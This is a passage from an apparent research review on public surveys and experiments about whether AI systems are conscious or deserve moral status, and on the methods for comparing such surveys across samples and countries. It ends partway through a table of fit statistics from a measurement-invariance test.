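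Pets are also a special case. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that when people were asked to think emotionally instead of deliberatively, they favoured humans less and showed a stronger preference for dogs over other animals. The researchers suggest that people especially like dogs, but on reflection give dogs, pigs, chimpanzees and elephants roughly equal status. A Moral Machine that used pigs instead of pets might therefore have found a stronger preference for humans, even among players who thought pigs and dogs had the same status.

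### Robots in the dilemma

*Saving the robot or the human?* (Nijssen, Müller and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments of this kind with robots. Participants decided whether to sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a human-looking robot or an obviously mechanical robot. Some participants first read a neutral story about this individual, while others read one that gave it human qualities, such as compassion or thoughts of its own.

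*Caring About Robots* (2019) reports that participants sacrificed robots more often than humans, but were more reluctant to sacrifice a robot when it looked human or the story humanised it. A second experiment tested two parts of the story separately and found that describing the robot's feelings protected it more than describing its ability to act on its own initiative.

The LMU press release *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) reports that "many" participants were ready to sacrifice injured people for a robot with emotional qualities, but gives no percentage. The Outline called the headline an overstatement, which seems fair because participants still gave up robots more readily than humans. Markus Paulus, one of the researchers, concludes in the release that participants "attributed a certain moral status to the robot".

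The effect of the stories supports Paulus better than the sacrifices do. The injured people were the same whichever story participants read, and having feelings does not make a robot more useful or expensive, so the feelings themselves probably made the difference. But the story had told participants that the robot felt things, so their answers suggest only that a robot with feelings would matter to them, not that they think any real robot has feelings. After reading about a compassionate robot, some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

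*Sacrificing the One for the Many* (2020), a study from Boise State University, did not find the same effect. Describing a human, a dog or a human-looking robot in humanising rather than neutral terms made no significant difference. Participants again sacrificed robots more often than humans, but they sacrificed dogs about as rarely as humans. This is surprising, since almost all adults in the boat study would let 100 dogs drown to save one person. One possible reason is that participants had to sacrifice the dog themselves, and many people who would rescue a person before a dog may still refuse to kill a dog. However, Caviola et al. (2020) found people more willing to harm animals than humans in such dilemmas, so the Boise result needs repeating.

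Telling participants that a robot has exactly the same mind as a human may not isolate the effect of status, because people resist the premise. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) found in six experiments that participants denied robots qualities such as consciousness, a soul and empathy, even when the robots were described as indistinguishable from humans. The robots' lack of a biological origin helped to explain this. In another experiment, describing the robots as workers in hazardous environments made participants less likely to think the robots could understand being harmed, and lowered moral concern for them. The researchers compare this to the way people play down the minds of animals they eat.

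Dilemmas often give the robot this kind of job. A participant who sends a mine-clearing robot to its destruction may have decided, partly because destroying it is convenient, that it cannot suffer. The low moral status the participant gives the robot would then be a result of the choice as well as a reason for it.

### What a Moral Machine for AI minds could establish

A large online game about AI systems could show which features affect people's choices. If the game randomly varied whether otherwise identical robots had feelings, a human face or a high price, researchers could compare how much each feature made players more likely to spare a robot. Including ordinary objects of the same value would help separate concern for the robot from concern for property. The game could also show whether any players would save an AI system instead of a human, and which kinds of system they would save.

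Asking players to choose between saving a human and saving an AI system could not show how many people think AI systems have moral status. If 95% of players saved the human, they might include people who think the system has no moral status and people who think it matters nearly as much as a human. The other 5% might have saved the system because they think it could save more lives later.

It would also be unclear what the AI system stood to lose. Mamak asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is gone but all its data are stored online. In Sparrow's hospital scenario, switching off the AI fuses its circuit boards, so the loss is permanent. A player who believed an AI system had the same moral status as a human could still save the human because the system had a backup.

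Questions that don't make people choose between victims avoid some of these problems. Sentience Institute's *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* describes a 2009 measure in which people select from a list the entities they feel morally obliged to show concern for, and can select all or none. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) had people rate AI systems, animals and objects separately. Participants thought ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, but they generally rated AI systems higher on whether they could be treated rightly or wrongly than on their capacity to feel. They also held a self-driving Tesla as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, though that rating would be a poor guide to whether the car itself could be wronged.

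Other researchers ask about mistreatment directly. Ladak and colleagues varied eleven features of AI systems and found that each made harming the system seem more wrong. A human-like body and prosocial behaviour, such as cooperation, were among the features with the strongest effects. Participants only compared one AI system with another, so the results do not show how wrong participants thought it was to harm either one. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 201 participants watched videos of people physically mistreating one of three robots, which ranged from a spider-like machine to a humanoid. No human life was at stake, so participants' disapproval could not depend on whether sacrificing the robot would save someone.

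*Moral Concern for AI* tested behaviour with an "AI Harm Game", in which 498 Americans played three rounds with the chatbot GPT-4o. In each round they could harm it for a small cash bonus, after which it vividly simulated suffering, or refrain and receive its thanks. On average they harmed it in 1.4 rounds and so refrained in more than half, although most doubted that AI systems could suffer. Those who refrained may have given it the benefit of the doubt, or may simply have found its simulated suffering unpleasant to read.

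A survey could separate such motives by removing them one at a time. Suppose someone torments an AI system they own, in private and for no gain, and nobody ever finds out. Respondents could say whether this is wrong and, if so, whether it wrongs the system or is only bad for the person's character. Researchers could measure duties of care by asking whether the owner should accept a small monthly cost to spare the system distress, then raising the cost. To test whether respondents would protect a system when nothing else is at stake, they could describe an abandoned one that a passer-by can save from permanent destruction by pressing a button. Asking the same questions about a toaster, a beetle and a dog would show how much of the concern was a dislike of waste, and roughly where respondents placed the AI system among beings whose status they had already thought about.

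## What surveys of AI consciousness and moral status have found

According to published surveys, 17% of Americans think sentient AI already exists, one in three people believe their AI might be conscious, and three quarters of Americans think a sentient AI would deserve respect. These figures come from different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Two projects supply them. Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. It asks American adults about "robots/AIs" and explains sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, consults people in some 70 countries online every two months. Between them, the two projects ask five kinds of question that headlines often confuse:

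| Question | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is any AI sentient today? | AIMS, US, 2024 | 17% yes |
| Could an AI ever be sentient? | AIMS, US, 2024 | 35% yes |
| Would a sentient AI deserve respect? | AIMS, US, 2021 | 75% agreed |
| Should a sentient AI have legal rights? | AIMS, US, 2023 | 38% agreed |
| Has an AI ever truly understood your emotions or seemed conscious? | Global Dialogues, 2025 | 36% yes |

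The same person can give very different answers to these questions. Someone may be sure that no present system feels anything, think that a future one could, and want people to treat it decently without giving it the right to sue. Someone else may remember a chatbot that seemed conscious but be quite certain that it wasn't.

### Conscious now, or conscious one day

AIMS asks whether any existing AI is sentient, and respondents can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 respondents in all, and found that 18.8% said yes, with no significant change between waves. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report the latest published wave, from November and December 2024. Of its 1,099 respondents, 17%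 said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure.

So many people are unsure that neither side has a majority. One could accurately report either that only one American in six thinks sentient AI exists or that most Americans do not deny that it does.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 825 American adults through Prolific, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They also emailed invitations to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 582 took part, about 6% of those who received one. The researchers defined an AI as having subjective experience if it perceives or feels anything from its own point of view, which includes seeing and hearing as well as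 feeling pleasure and pain.

Members of the public gave a median probability of 5% that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, 30% that one would exist by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. The median probability that no such system would ever exist was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers.

The 5% is the median probability the public gave for conscious AI in 2024, not the share of people who believe in it. At least a quarter gave a probability of zero, and at least a quarter gave 25% or more. AIMS would probably have recorded many people in the second group as "not sure", so its 17% is compatible with the 5% median. The wider definition may also have raised the probabilities, since Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may be more sceptical when a question stresses pleasure and pain.

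Other respondents in the same survey named the years by which they thought AI with subjective experience would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, instead of estimating the chance by fixed dates. The public's median year for 90% was 2075, but people given fixed dates put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Respondents who had to name years could not answer "never", much as Moral Machine participants had no equality option. The two versions of the question did not differ significantly on when the chance would reach 50%.

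Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist, 61% to be a fair judge, and only 31% to chat convincingly online. Among AI researchers, the figures were 43%, 33% and 21%. If AI systems come to do these tasks as well as people, respondents who thought the tasks required subjective experience will have to change their minds or conclude that the systems have it.

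*Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, a study of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, found a similar link between ability and expected consciousness. The more experience people attributed to AI, meaning the capacity to sense and feel, the more likely they were to call it conscious today. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, was the better predictor of whether they expected it to be conscious in the future. The five countries differed in how much consciousness people attributed to current AI, but differed less for future AI. The spread in a ranking of countries by belief in AI consciousness might therefore depend on whether people were asked about the present or the future.

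Members of the public in Dreksler's survey rated experts' views as more important than the public's for determining whether an AI system has subjective experience. Of these respondents, 78% rated the views of technical AI experts as very or extremely important, compared with 73% for neuroscientists and psychologists, 48% for the AI system itself, and 45% for the public. Citing the survey as evidence that AI is or is not conscious would give the respondents an authority that most of them do not claim.

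### What a sentient AI would deserve

Many surveys tell people to assume that an AI is sentient and then ask how it should be treated. The answers don't measure how many people think such an AI exists. In the first AIMS wave, from November and December 2021, 74.91% of 1,232 adults agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, while 48.25% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. Support differed by 27 percentage points even though the same people responded to both statements about the same hypothetical AIs. Some may have taken "respect" to mean ordinary courtesy, which takes little effort and which people also show to objects such as flags and graves.

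These percentages include "somewhat agree" as agreement and exclude "no opinion" responses. If a fifth of respondents had no opinion on respect, for example, the 75% would be 60% of the whole sample.

Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake, a question closer to the philosophical idea of moral status. For AI with subjective experience, 43% of the public agreed and 32% disagreed, while 46% of the AI researchers agreed. Public agreement fell by about half, to 22%, for AI without subjective experience. Support was higher for protecting animals (91%), the environment (91%) and business corporations (49%).

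The 48-percentage-point gap between animals and AI is striking because the question stipulated that the AI had experiences. Either many respondents think something besides experience matters, such as being alive, or they did not fully accept the premise, as happened in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on anti-robot bias. The 91% for the environment supports the first explanation, since few people think a river feels anything.

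Sentience seems to be the most important single consideration when people compare the moral standing of beings in general. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, reports a study of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, recruited through Toloka, an online platform for paid tasks. In all six countries, the moral standing participants gave an entity was more strongly related to its perceived sentience than to its perceived agency or other abilities.

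This result usefully extends earlier evidence, most of which came from Western participants. The samples average about 210 people per country, but finding a correlation takes fewer people than measuring a national percentage. The result does not imply that people in these countries grant moral standing to AI. Someone who believes that only sentience matters morally and that no machine is sentient would fit the pattern perfectly. The correlation also does not establish whether perceived sentience or moral concern comes first.

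Experiments can help show what causes people's moral concern for AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 participants descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous made AI seem more threatening. Describing it as sentient had no consistent effect on which policies participants supported, which suggests that moral concern does not lead directly to a view about the law.

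People will usually have to decide how to treat an AI system without being told whether it is sentient. In Dreksler's survey, the median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before it deserved at least some moral consideration. Many philosophers and researchers who favour precaution would require only a realistic chance. The median probability for 2024 was 5%, so most respondents would probably have granted AI systems of that time no moral consideration on these grounds, but confirming this would require comparing each person's two answers.

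### Legal rights for an AI that can feel

*Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) surveyed 1,061 American adults on Prolific about nine groups, including sentient AI "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law should protect each group's welfare. They also said which groups include at least some "persons" and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. The table shows seven of the nine groups.

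| Group | Desired protection | Includes "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Unions | 67.7 | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| People more than 100 years from now | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Martínez and Winter conclude that laypeople generally do not favour granting legal protection to AI. This fits the last two columns but not the first. Respondents rated the law's current protection of sentient AI at 24 out of 100 and wanted about twice as much, 50. A campaigner could cite the same survey as evidence that Americans want the law to do more for sentient AI. The researchers discuss both implications and suggest that people may prefer forms of protection that do not involve personhood or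 lawsuits.

The question about "persons" also looks unreliable. Nearly three quarters of respondents said that unions include some persons, and more than half said the same of the environment. Some may have meant only that unions have human members and that people live in the environment. Respondents who read the question that way would have had no reason to say yes for AI, so AI's last place may partly reflect the wording.

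Support for AI rights depends a good deal on which right people are asked about. In Dreksler's survey, which also told people to assume that the AI had subjective experience, 55% of Americans agreed that it should be cared for and protected as people treat their pets, and 48% that it should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment. Support fell to 36% for some civil and political rights and to 33% for the autonomy to act outside human control. Duties had much more support, with 77% saying that such an AI should be held accountable for its actions and 85% that it should have a responsibility to treat other beings well.

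### "One in three people"

*How the World Lives with AI*, CIP's summary of Global Dialogues in 2025, lists among its main findings that "one in three people believe that their AI might be conscious." Further down, it reports that 36.3% "have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious."

The second sentence is much closer to what people were asked. Unlike the headline, which describes a present belief, it describes a past feeling and joins two experiences with "or". Someone who once received an unusually perceptive reply about a breakup could say yes without ever wondering whether the chatbot was conscious.

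Participants' examples suggest that this happened. Agnew, CIP's research director, lists some of the most widely endorsed answers to a follow-up question about what the AI had said or done. They include "The AI was able to give the feedback I expected" (45 participants agreed) and "By selecting what tasks I need" (38 agreed). Neither has much to do with consciousness. Thirty-nine agreed with an answer about the AI saying that it understands human feelings, which is more relevant.

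Agnew's own article puts the 36.3% under a heading saying that one third of people "have considered that AI might be conscious". The figure has therefore been presented as a feeling, a thought and a belief. A good question about belief might produce a higher number. If "might be conscious" covers everyone who doesn't deny it, the comparable share in the 2024 AIMS wave was 55%, counting those who said yes and those who were not sure. CIP's survey did not measure what its headline reports, so nobody can tell whether the true figure is above or below a third.

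The 36.3% figure also may not apply to people in general. CIP describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe and says that more than 6,000 people from 70 countries took part over seven rounds, but this figure comes from a single round with 1,023 respondents, about 15 per country. All of them were online and willing to spend time on a consultation about AI. In the same summary, CIP reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. Among the world's adults, that would be nearly four billion people, whereas the usual estimate is that somewhat more than a billion people use AI for any purpose. The participants evidently used AI much more than the world as a whole, and heavy users have had more chances to encounter a chatbot that seemed conscious.

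The regional contrasts are based on still fewer people. Agnew reports that respondents in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected AI consciousness, while those in Southern European regions remained open to it. If a region had 50 respondents, an estimate of 36% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, even with a random sample. A large difference between regions could still be detectable, but the result would need to be replicated before it could support a theory about culture.

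Global Dialogues asked more directly about consciousness when it had participants rate how convincing various behaviours would be as signs of it. Spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity convinced 58.3% of participants, significant learning over time 54.3%, and discussion of the AI's own goals 49.5%. Only 36.5% found statements of empathy convincing. Agnew names learning as the top answer, though the figure for spontaneous questions is higher. Empathy's last place is a little surprising, since the main question treated being understood emotionally and seeming conscious as a single experience, but many participants apparently distinguish between the two.

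### The same questionnaire in two American samples

Many studies in this field, including those by Dreksler and colleagues and by Martínez and Winter, recruit participants through Prolific. Researchers can pay for its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for a few traits. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues tested whether this option is good enough by giving the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and to the usual sample of 1,099, recruited through the polling company Ipsos and several other panels.

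The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Combined scores, which each average several items, differed too:

| Item or score | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Sentient AI is possible: no | 25% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: not sure | 40% | 34% |
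| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Perceived mind in AI | 45.61 | 40.62 |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Support for treating sentient AI well | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Caution about developing sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Support for activism on behalf of sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The two samples differed most on whether sentient AI exists. Nearly two thirds of Prolific respondents said it does not, compared with fewer than half of the Ipsos sample. Prolific respondents were less likely to think that sentient AI exists but more likely to think it possible, so adding a few points to one set of results would not reproduce the other.

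The samples were similar in age and sex but differed in education, politics, religion and experience with AI. In the Prolific sample, 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample, and only 0.7% had not finished high school, compared with 10.4%. Prolific respondents were more liberal and less religious, with 36% atheist, agnostic or of no religion, compared with 22%. They also had more experience with AI: 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29%, and 31% worked with AI, compared with 19%. Almost half of the Ipsos sample reported none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 16% of the Prolific sample.

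Pauketat and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the gaps in opinion. They used a decomposition, which estimates how much of a gap would disappear if both samples had the same mix of ages, incomes, politics, exposure to AI and other measured traits. For moral concern, the estimate was 4.3%, or about 0.02 points of the 0.43-point gap.

Accounting for these traits widened the unexplained gap in perceived mind between the two samples. People with more exposure to AI tended to attribute more mind to it, so the Prolific sample should have scored about 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample. It scored 5 points lower, which leaves about 7.2 points unexplained. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to make Prolific results nationally representative by adjusting for demographics. Reweighting had the same limit in the Moral Machine's census check, but here a second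 sample makes the unexplained difference visible.

The comparison does not prove that the Ipsos figures are right. The Ipsos sample matched the census on six traits, including education and income, but its members had joined survey panels and were not drawn at random from the population. Careless answers are another possible source of error, because people who click without reading will sometimes click "yes". But if the true share who believe sentient AI already exists were 11%, about 27% of the sample would have to have chosen among the three answers at random to produce 17%. That much carelessness seems unlikely, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

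Wording can matter more than the choice of panel. In the AIMS questionnaire, 57% of Prolific respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Seven months earlier, 31% of the public in Dreksler's survey, also on Prolific, agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience. Part of this difference arises because AIMS leaves out people without an opinion. Counting only those who agreed or disagreed would raise Dreksler's figure to 43%, still 14 points lower. The two panels differed by only 9 points when they answered identical questions about a ban.

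### Is belief in AI minds growing?

In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) writes that the general public is "showing an increasing readiness to attribute sentience to AI systems". She bases this on studies by Scott and colleagues (2023) and by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), and on AIMS. She argues that nobody can currently determine whether AI is conscious, and that researchers should study why people perceive it as conscious, a question they can answer.

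According to Comșa, most users in the study by Scott and colleagues were willing to call GPT-3, a voice chatbot and even a robot vacuum cleaner conscious to some degree. Colombatto and Fleming found that most people in a US sample saw some possibility of consciousness in large language models. People can see some possibility of consciousness and still think it unlikely. In Dreksler's survey, at least half of the public gave a probability of 5% or more, yet the researchers concluded that people think present AI systems are unlikely to have subjective experience. Neither the study by Scott and colleagues nor the one by Colombatto and Fleming, both cited by Comșa, can establish an increase in such beliefs, because each asked its own question at one time.

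Of the three, only AIMS has repeated its questions over several years. The share who said that sentient AI exists was 18.8% in the 2021 and 2023 data, with no significant change, and 17% in 2024. In 2021, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and in 2023, 71% did. These figures cover only the United States, and they do not show the public becoming more ready to call AI sentient.

The combined scores for perceived mind and for moral concern did rise between 2021 and 2023. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a paper on whether language models have coherent preferences, cites AIMS for "observed increases in attributed sentience" and infers that society increasingly recognises AI's potential moral status. But the score for perceived mind combines ratings of thinking with ratings of feeling, so it can rise because people find AI cleverer, as many did after ChatGPT appeared between the two waves.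 In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people who thought ChatGPT could feel no more than a rock still rated AI systems' capacity to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants.

*Beyond Mimicry* also lists 69% support for banning sentient AI as a sign of public support for AI welfare. (Pauketat and colleagues give 62% for 2023, presumably from a different wave or wording.) But some people may want a ban to prevent AI from suffering and others because they fear AI, and the figure does not separate the two. In Dreksler's survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

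Scientific American makes a more modest claim, that "a growing number of users" see their chatbots as conscious, and supports it with stories from online forums and podcasts. This is probably true, because as more people use chatbots, the number who see them as conscious will grow even if the percentage stays the same. The claim is therefore compatible with the flat AIMS results and does not imply that the average person has become more willing to believe in AI minds.

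The latest published AIMS wave was collected at the end of 2024, and people have since had two more years with far more capable systems. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025. A fourth year of answers to the same yes-or-no question would test for a trend much better than any comparison between different surveys, though only in one country.

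## Whether a question means the same in every country

If a survey asks people in two countries how wrong it is to harm an AI system, and the average answer is higher in the second, the difference may arise because people there care more about AI systems, because the translator chose a milder word for "wrong", or because people there are more inclined to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Comparing the averages makes sense only if the question measures the same thing on the same scale in both countries, a condition statisticians call measurement invariance.

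### An answer is not an attitude

The usual model treats each answer as an imperfect sign of an attitude that nobody can observe directly:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood and accidental presses.

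Suppose attitudes to AI systems run from 0 (they don't matter at all) to 10, and the average is 5 in both country A and country B. People rate the statement "It is wrong to harm an AI system" from 1 to 7. The loading is 0.4 in both countries, but the wording sounds milder in B's language, so the intercept is 1.5 in A and 2.3 in B. The average answers are then:

- Country A: 1.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.5
- Country B: 2.3 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3

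Country A's average answer falls below the midpoint of 4, and country B's falls above it. If the answers in each country have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 25% of people in A and 45% in B choose 5 or more. A newspaper could report that people in B are almost twice as likely to grant AI moral status, although the two countries have the same average attitude.

A single question can't reveal the mistake, because an average of 4.3 could equally come from A's intercept and a warmer attitude (1.5 + 0.4 × 7). Researchers therefore ask several questions about the same attitude and test how far the model's numbers agree between countries. There are three levels of agreement:

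| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same questions belong together | Which questions belong together, but not scores |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly the attitude goes with other things, such as using AI |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average attitudes |

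*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that with equal loadings, a one-unit increase in the attitude has the same meaning in every country. The scales may still start from different points. If the intercepts are also equal, two people with the same attitude tend to give the same answer whichever country they live in.

Many interesting results don't require the highest level of measurement invariance, equal intercepts across countries. For example, the six-country finding that moral standing goes most closely with perceived sentience is based on links within each country, so a difference in intercepts would not affect it. Ranking countries by how much moral status they grant AI does require equal intercepts.

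The test can succeed and still miss a bias that affects every question equally. If something other than the attitude raises every answer in B by 0.8, the differences between questions stay the same and the model still fits. Its estimate of B's average attitude rises by 2 points, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

### What the Moral Machine's pictures solved

For each of the nine added languages, Awad and colleagues had two bilingual native speakers translate the Moral Machine site and translate it back. Comparing the back-translation with the original exposes omissions and badly chosen words.

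The researchers also considered whether language might have produced the three clusters of countries. French seemed the most likely cause, because several former French colonies were in the same cluster as France. Spanish seemed less likely, because Spain was in a different cluster from most of Latin America. The researchers repeated the analysis after removing every response for which the player had opened the written description, which left only choices based on the drawings. The same clusters appeared, with "some minimal changes, especially in regard to the French-related countries". That wording could mean that those countries changed the least or the most.

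The check is good evidence that the wording of the descriptions did not create the clusters. A drawing of a child or a dog means much the same thing in Seoul and São Paulo. Players chose between two outcomes, so there was no rating scale on which they could tend to agree, pick extremes or stay in the middle. The software also switched the left and right outcomes at random, so a habit of clicking on one side would not have favoured any type of character.

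Some problems remain even with pictures. Drawings of an executive or a homeless person are harder to recognise than one of a dog, and players who didn't recognise them would appear to have weaker preferences. Phones showed only one outcome at a time, with smaller characters. The supplement reports some differences between phone and desktop responses, though none was very large or changed the direction of a preference. Results from a country where most people played on phones could therefore differ slightly from results from one where most used a desktop.

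Careless clicking would act like a lower loading. If a fifth of American clicks had been random, the American age effect of 0.49 would have been about 0.39, which is roughly Japan's figure. A fairly small difference in attention could therefore look like a cultural difference of that size, though this doesn't imply that Japanese players were careless. Leaving out the written descriptions would not remove this problem.

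### Words that no picture can settle

A survey can't illustrate consciousness the way the Moral Machine illustrated its crash scenarios, so it has to rely on words. In French, "conscience" means both consciousness and moral conscience, so a respondent asked whether an AI has it might think the question is about whether the system feels anything or about whether it knows right from wrong. Back-translation would probably miss this ambiguity, because a competent translator would turn the word back into "consciousness".

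"Moral status" is a philosopher's term that many English speakers have never used. A translator has to paraphrase it, perhaps as "deserves consideration" or "matters for its own sake", and different paraphrases may get different answers even within one language. "AI" is more familiar, but it may make one person think of a chatbot and another of a factory robot or a police camera. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that moral concern in the American AIMS survey was much higher for "sentient AI" than for "all AI". A translation that made people think of a more human-like machine might also raise moral concern.

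Adding "human-like" to a question about animal minds can change the answer. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, questioned 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities. Participants generally said that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they denied that animals have human-like thoughts. Cultures varied more on whether animals have human-like feelings. If a survey question about an AI's "feelings" were loosely translated as "human feelings" in another language, the added word might produce what looked like a cultural difference.

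People's ideas about minds share some structure across countries. In *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, Weisman, Legare and colleagues asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu questions such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. In all five countries, answers about cognitive abilities formed a separate group from answers about bodily sensations. But adults in Ghana and Vanuatu did not separate emotions from thinking and perceiving, so a questionnaire that scores an AI's "emotions" and "thinking" separately might not match how adults there group mental abilities.

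*How Does the Mind Grow?* also reports a shared structure in how adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Britain and the United States think about the mind. When asked when mental capacities first emerge, adults in all six countries grouped experiences such as fear, hunger and pain together, apart from reflection and evaluation, which they thought developed later. This makes it more plausible that a question about whether an AI can suffer could work across cultures, but it doesn't establish that answers would have the same baseline in each country.

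### A German "will" and an English "could"

A recent survey on AI illustrates how an intercept can shift despite careful translation. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries about digital technology and AI, including their military uses. They wrote the questionnaire in German, and the polling company Ipsos translated it into English and then from English into the other languages. Linguists who had not worked on the translation reviewed the result.

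Four of the statements concerned the risks of AI. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and the published wordings make it possible to compare the German version (translated literally here) with the British one:

| Risk | German version | British version | Germany | UK | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI "will destroy many jobs" | AI "is likely to cause widespread job displacement" | 4.49 | 5.36 | 0.87 |
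| Human survival | Uncontrolled AI "will" be an existential threat | Unchecked AI "could" pose existential threats | 5.03 | 5.60 | 0.57 |
| Control | "We risk losing control" | "We risk losing control" | 5.05 | 5.34 | 0.29 |
| Manipulation of voters | AI "will" make it possible | AI "will" allow it | 5.11 | 5.28 | 0.17 |

The German versions of the statements about jobs and human survival made stronger claims, and those two statements show the largest gaps between the countries. The British average is 0.48 points higher across all four statements, but only 0.23 points higher across the two with matching wording. The translation may therefore account for about half of the apparent difference in worry.

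Germans may also be less worried about jobs than about the other risks. Giving half of a German sample the weaker wording would test this. Germany had the lowest score for worry about jobs of all nine countries, but anyone who saw only the English questionnaire would have no reason to suspect a problem with the German wording.

### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use a scale. Some tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the ends of the scale, and others prefer the middle. Survey researchers call these habits response styles, and how common each one is varies between countries. East Asian respondents, for instance, tend to choose the ends less often than Americans do.

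The survey by Jungherr and colleagues contains a rough check on the habit of agreeing. Respondents rated the statement that their country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and also the statement that military force is never justified. Someone who rates one statement 6 should rate the other about 2, for a total of 8. The average totals were 8.7 in the United States, 9.0 in Britain and 10.8 in Taiwan, where the average was above 5 for both statements.

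Some respondents may have taken the second statement to be about wars of aggression, in which case they did not contradict themselves. But if the totals reflect a habit of agreeing, the habit raised each answer in Taiwan by about a point more than in the United States. That is more than twice Taiwan's lead on the benefits of AI (5.00 to 4.55). People in Taiwan agreed slightly less than Americans with the statements about AI's risks, so the habit can't have affected every answer equally unless they are much less worried about AI than Americans are.

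Answers were less spread out in China and Taiwan. When people rated a weapon that kills without human intervention, the standard deviation was about 1.4 in both, compared with more than 1.9 in the United States, Britain and Germany. Either an aversion to the ends of the scale or closer agreement among respondents would produce this narrower spread.

Willingness to admit uncertainty varied even more. Some respondents answered none of the six questions on military AI, mainly because they chose "cannot assess". That option alone accounted for 28.5% of respondents in France, 7.2% in Taiwan and 6.6% in China. Jungherr and colleagues think these people have not yet formed strong views, but admitting uncertainty may also be more acceptable in some countries. The people who did not answer were more opposed to lethal autonomy and saw fewer benefits in AI than those who did, so leaving them out would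 probably overstate average support, especially in France. The main analysis replaces the missing answers with statistical estimates.

### Tests of AI scales

Jungherr and colleagues tested their six questions on military AI for measurement invariance, using responses from the 7,903 people who answered at least one. They measured each model's fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit. If the CFI falls by more than 0.010 when a model requires more parameters to be equal across countries, researchers conventionally conclude that the countries differ in those parameters.

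| Model | Same structure | Same loadings | Same intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attitude to military AI | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Separate attitudes to lethal and non-lethal uses | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.977 |

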